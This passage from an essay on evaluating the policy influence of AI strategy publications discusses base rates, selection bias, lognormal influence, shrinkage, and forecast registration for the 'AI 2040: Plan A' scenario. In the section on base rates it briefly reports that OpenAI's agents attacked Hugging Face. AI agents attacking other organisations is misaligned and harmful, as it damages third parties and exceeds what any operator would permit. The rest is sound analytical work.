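His own answer, 0.081, is half of this. The 5 points mattered most, and he based them mainly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now had a senior job at DeepMind. He thought a better estimate might be anywhere from less than 0.5 to more than 5 points, which changes the result at least tenfold. This calculation is easier to dispute than a bare ratio because each step is visible. But after four years he still didn't know what Dafoe's job was worth, and waiting decades longer might not help.

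### Famous texts are a biased sample

Estimates for a new publication often start from well-known ones, and this can go badly wrong even if every case history is accurate. Suppose that an evaluator studies five famous AI strategy publications and finds that four of them changed a policy. The apparent success rate is 80%. Now suppose that authors published 200 such texts in the same years and that the other 195 changed nothing. The real rate is 4 in 200, or 2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

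The two rates differ by a factor of 40 because fame is partly a result of influence. People still discuss *Superintelligence* and METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies largely because they believe these publications had an effect. The impact case studies from British universities have the same bias, since each university chose its own successes.

To avoid this, an evaluator can fix the list before looking for effects. For example, they could investigate a random sample of the AI policy reports that twenty named organisations published in 2021. This is dull work because most of the reports will have done little, but those cases are missing from the famous examples.

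The evaluator also has to choose a reference class, the set of past texts used to calculate the base rate. The 200 authors were not all equally likely to succeed. Suppose 20 of the texts came from groups that officials already knew, and three of the four successes were among them. The success rate for these groups is then 15%, which is a fairer starting point for a new report from such a group. But that rate is based on only three successes, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%. A narrower class fits the new text better but contains fewer cases, so the evaluator should try two or three classes and report how much the estimate changes.

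### When a few texts have most of the influence

A random sample removes the bias towards famous texts but creates another difficulty if influence is very unequal, as it probably is. In Sempere's experiment with the nine grants, many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant, and one attributed 71% to GovAI's. Linch Zhang, who took part in the earlier experiment, commented that the impact of research depends heavily on whether very specific events follow, such as one funder making a better decision because of one report. Reach can be very unequal too. The 80,000 Hours video about *AI 2027* got 8.9 million views, when its makers had expected 50,000 at most.

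A lognormal distribution is a common way to describe such quantities. It means that the logarithm of influence follows a bell curve, which is roughly what happens when influence is the product of many factors, such as the number of readers, their power and how persuasive they find the text. The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, and a larger σ means more inequality. The share of all influence held by the top 1% of texts is

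1 − Φ(2.33 − σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x, and 2.33 is the point that only 1% of the curve exceeds.

If σ = 2, the top 1% of texts have about 37% of the influence and the bottom half have about 2%. A random sample of 20 texts has a 0.99²⁰ = 82% chance of containing none of the top 1%. The other 99% of texts have an average influence of only 63% of the true average, so most evaluators who sampled carefully would conclude that strategy publications are worth much less than they are. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the top 1%, they would need about 300 texts, which would take one person nearly six years at a week per text.

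Nobody has measured σ for AI strategy publications, and the answer depends heavily on it. The top 1% of publications would have 9% of the influence if σ = 1, and 75% if σ = 3. Sempere's 15 works cannot establish the value of σ, because he chose works that were very different from one another.

It is therefore best to combine a random sample, which shows what usually happens, with a deliberate search for the largest successes, because a few rare texts may account for much of the total influence. The evaluator also needs to count how many texts were published, so that the successes do not look more common than they are.

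### Pulling an estimate towards the average

Once an evaluator has a reference class, they can use it to correct an estimate for a particular text. An estimate far above the average is more likely than others to contain an error in the text's favour, so it should be moved back towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage:

shrunk estimate = class mean + [spread² / (spread² + error²)] × (estimate − class mean)

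The spread is the standard deviation of true influence within the class, and the error is the standard error of the new estimate. Suppose that reports of a certain kind bring laws forward by 1 month on average, with a spread of 1 month. An evaluator estimates that a new report will gain 5 months, with an error of 2. The result is

1 + [1 / (1 + 4)] × (5 − 1) = 1.8 months.

This is the same formula that described how far Brazilian officials moved towards a study's result, with k equal to 0.2. If the evaluator could reduce the error to half a month, k would rise to 0.8 and the result to 4.2 months, so careful case work has a large effect on how much weight a surprising estimate gets.

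The spread has to be that of the texts' true influence. Errors in past estimates make the texts look more different than they are. If the past estimates have a spread of 2.2 months and a typical error of 2 months, the true spread is about √(2.2² − 2²) = 0.9 months.

The formula assumes that influence follows a bell curve, so it works poorly when a few texts matter far more than the rest. On a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1 month, about one text in 30,000 would gain 5 months or more, so the formula treats almost all of a high estimate as error. In a lognormal class with the same mean and σ = 2, about one text in 28 would gain that much. The formula would therefore tend to underestimate the texts that a funder most wants to find.

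Shrinking the logarithms instead partly solves this problem. In this lognormal class, the typical (median) text gains only 0.135 months. Suppose the estimate of 5 months could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, which is an error of 1 on the logarithmic scale. Shrinkage then gives a median of 2.4 months and an expected value of 3.6 months, twice what normal shrinkage gave.

But zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, and some publications have no effect or do harm. Sempere ran into this when he averaged his researchers' estimates with a method that only works for positive numbers, and some of them had given grants a negative value. An evaluator can get round the problem by treating the cases separately. If a text has a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 7% chance of doing good worth 20 units on average and a 3% chance of doing harm worth −15, its expected value is

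0.07 × 20 − 0.03 × 15 = 0.95 units.

The base rate for harm is probably the hardest of these numbers to find, because organisations seldom report it.

### Does a base rate from 2015–2023 apply in 2026?

Reference classes consist of old cases, and AI policy has changed quickly. When Musk and Altman read *Superintelligence*, few politicians had an opinion on AI risk and there were few other books on the subject. By 2026, a vice president had read a scenario about superintelligence and several governments had laws on advanced AI.

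These changes have opposite effects on a proposal's chance of changing policy. Officials have more reason to look for proposals, so they may adopt more of them. But far more people are writing proposals, which makes each one easier to replace. Suppose 4 of the 200 texts published between 2015 and 2023 changed a policy. If governments now adopt twice as many ideas from five times as many texts, the rate falls from 2% to 0.8% (8 in 1,000).

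A single event can also change a plan's odds within weeks. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. Lawfare interviewed Kokotajlo about it on 3 August. According to the host, the authors had already raised their probability for the plan from 15% to 18% and cut their probability for the default, an all-out race, from 30% to 20%. They did this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If the deal happens, the attack may deserve more credit than the scenario. A base rate from years without such attacks is also a poor guide to how governments will respond to the next one.

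Some findings should stay valid for longer than success rates do. For example, cities were more likely to adopt a tested change when they only had to alter a letter they were already sending, and there is no obvious reason AI would make it easier for governments to start new procedures. An evaluator can use older cases to learn how proposals succeed or fail, and give more weight to recent cases when estimating how often they succeed.

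### What retrospectives can correct

Past evaluations can improve forecasts, because the alternative is usually an author's own hopes, and even a rough correction can improve on those. But a precise base rate drawn from them is doubtful, because the cases are few and selected, most of the influence may come from texts that the sample misses, and the world has changed since.

The simplest use of past evaluations is to correct overconfidence. If a think tank has made forty predictions at around 80% that its proposals would reach a bill, and half of them came true, it should treat its next 80% as closer to 50%. It should base the correction on its own record where possible, because people err in different ways. Prieto found that calibration varied a lot between Open Philanthropy staff, and suggested that they look at their own results before following the organisation's average. GiveWell's finding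 about timelines is also relevant to claims of acceleration, because an author who expects a report to bring a law forward by a year may be too optimistic about timing, as a charity may be about when its project will finish.

Retrospectives can also show at which stage attempts at influence most often fail. Suppose that a think tank has published 40 reports. Thirty led to a meeting with officials, 12 contributed wording to a draft, and one affected a final law. Three quarters of the reports already led to a meeting, though staff may have assumed that they needed more meetings. The largest proportional drop came between the draft and the law, so the next grant might be better spent on someone who follows bills through committee. This analysis does not require a counterfactual estimate for each report, and a modest number of cases is enough because failures are common.

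Patterns found in past evaluations can mislead if nobody tests them again. Sempere noticed that grantees with experience in the work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. A funder that therefore supports only experienced people will find fewer new authors and never learn what the rejected applicants would have achieved. It could set aside a small part of its budget for applicants the rule would exclude, and compare their results with those of experienced grantees.

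### Registering forecasts for *AI 2040: Plan A*

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July, after spending most of the previous year on it. They wrote that they might start another big scenario, but that such projects take a great deal of time. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* "blew up bigger than expected" and that they had wanted to build on that success. This is a case for shrinkage (adjusting an estimate toward the average), because the successor to an unusually successful text will usually do less well, even if it is just as good.

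The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls its scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies publish all their research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would control the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and put them in data centres open to the other side's auditors. If the deal collapsed, either side could disable the data centres built since the deal began, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction".

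The 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the authors' estimate of a 5–20% chance that Plan A "or something like it" happens. The summary of the interview gives no deadline and does not define "something like it", so the forecast is hard to score. It also measures the chance that the plan happens, not the scenario's influence.

An evaluator could register better forecasts for a publication like this one as follows:

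1. Write the questions before publication. Give each a date, a source that will settle it and a rule for borderline cases.
2. Record two probabilities for each question, one for the world as it is and one for a world without the text.
3. Ask several people to forecast independently, including someone who expects the text to fail. Store the answers where nobody can change them.
4. Let someone with no stake in the text decide the results.
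5. Do the same for every publication from the same group, including the ones it later prefers to forget.

Five questions for *AI 2040* could have looked like this on 9 July 2026. The probabilities are invented.

| Question | Date | Chance with the text | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least three groups unconnected to the authors publish year-by-year plans for AI that respond to *AI 2040* by name? | 9 July 2027 | 40% | 0% |
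| Does a member of Congress name the scenario in a hearing or floor speech, excluding hearings where its authors testify? | 9 July 2027 | 50% | 0% |
| Does anyone introduce a bill in Congress that caps the share of computing power an AI company can use for research and development? | 3 January 2029 | 12% | 10% |
| Do the United States and China sign an agreement that lets each inspect the other's AI data centres? | 31 December 2029 | 4% | 3.9% |
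| If an American president orders an AI company to stop or slow training before 20 January 2029, does a White House official cite the scenario in public within 90 days? | 20 April 2029 | 10% | 0% |

The question about other groups' plans comes from *Additional research for Plan A*, published a day after the scenario, in which the AI Futures Project asked for more scenarios that recommend a course of action. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was pleased that *AI 2027* had clearly inspired one called "Europe 2031". The cap on research computing also appears in the 80,000 Hours interview, in a list of smaller policies that suggests using 80% of computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Kokotajlo recommended a similar cap to the Senate in September, so a bill with such a cap might be due more to his testimony than to the scenario.

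Only the probabilities that assume the text was published can be scored against what happens. If a member of Congress names *AI 2040*, that will count as uptake, because nobody could name a text that did not exist. The bill and the agreement matter much more, but the scenario's estimated influence on them is the difference between their probabilities with and without the text, which no outcome can confirm. If the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029, the forecaster will still have to investigate what caused it.

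Suppose that the questions about other groups' plans and about Congress resolve as yes, the bill and the agreement as no, and no president gives the order, which voids the last question. The Brier score is then

[(0.40 − 1)² + (0.50 − 1)² + 0.12² + 0.04²] / 4 = 0.16.

Four results are far too few to judge a forecaster. Twenty publications with five questions each would give up to a hundred, but the answers for one publication will tend to be correlated, since a text that nobody reads fails on most of the questions. Rare outcomes also make forecasts look better than they are. If 2% of texts change a law, someone who gives every text a 2% chance scores 0.0196, while someone who gives every text no chance scores 0.02. Both scores look excellent, so the evaluator has to compare a forecaster's score with the score from using the base rate.

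The questions should also cover possible harm. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the researcher Richard Ngo thinks the team's work inadvertently reinforces the idea of a race with China, and that Ngo might be right. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario before the international deal, because he now thinks serious domestic regulation would make a deal easier. Whoever settles the question about Congress should therefore record whether the member used the scenario to argue for a slowdown or for beating China.

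Early readers disagreed about whether politicians would use the plan. In the EA Forum thread *AI 2040*, one commenter found much of the text too "out there" for policymakers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the whole scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, suggests a more modest purpose for the plan. Voters could use it to demand that any politician with a different AI policy describe a future at least as good.

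Kokotajlo hopes the plan will be useful in a crisis. The Croatian news site tportal, citing the Washington Post, reports that he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that terms like "Plan A" will already be part of the public debate by then. If he is right, the scenario might have almost no visible effect for years and then matter a great deal within a week. An evaluation after twelve months would be too early to capture that effect, and if no crisis comes, his hope will never be tested.

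An evaluator can prepare for the crisis now. "Mutually assured compute destruction" is a distinctive search term, but "Plan A" is too common to be much use. The evaluator could also collect what officials and their advisers said about inspecting Chinese data centres before 9 July 2026. If a president turns to a deal involving such inspections, these records could show whether the White House already had the idea.
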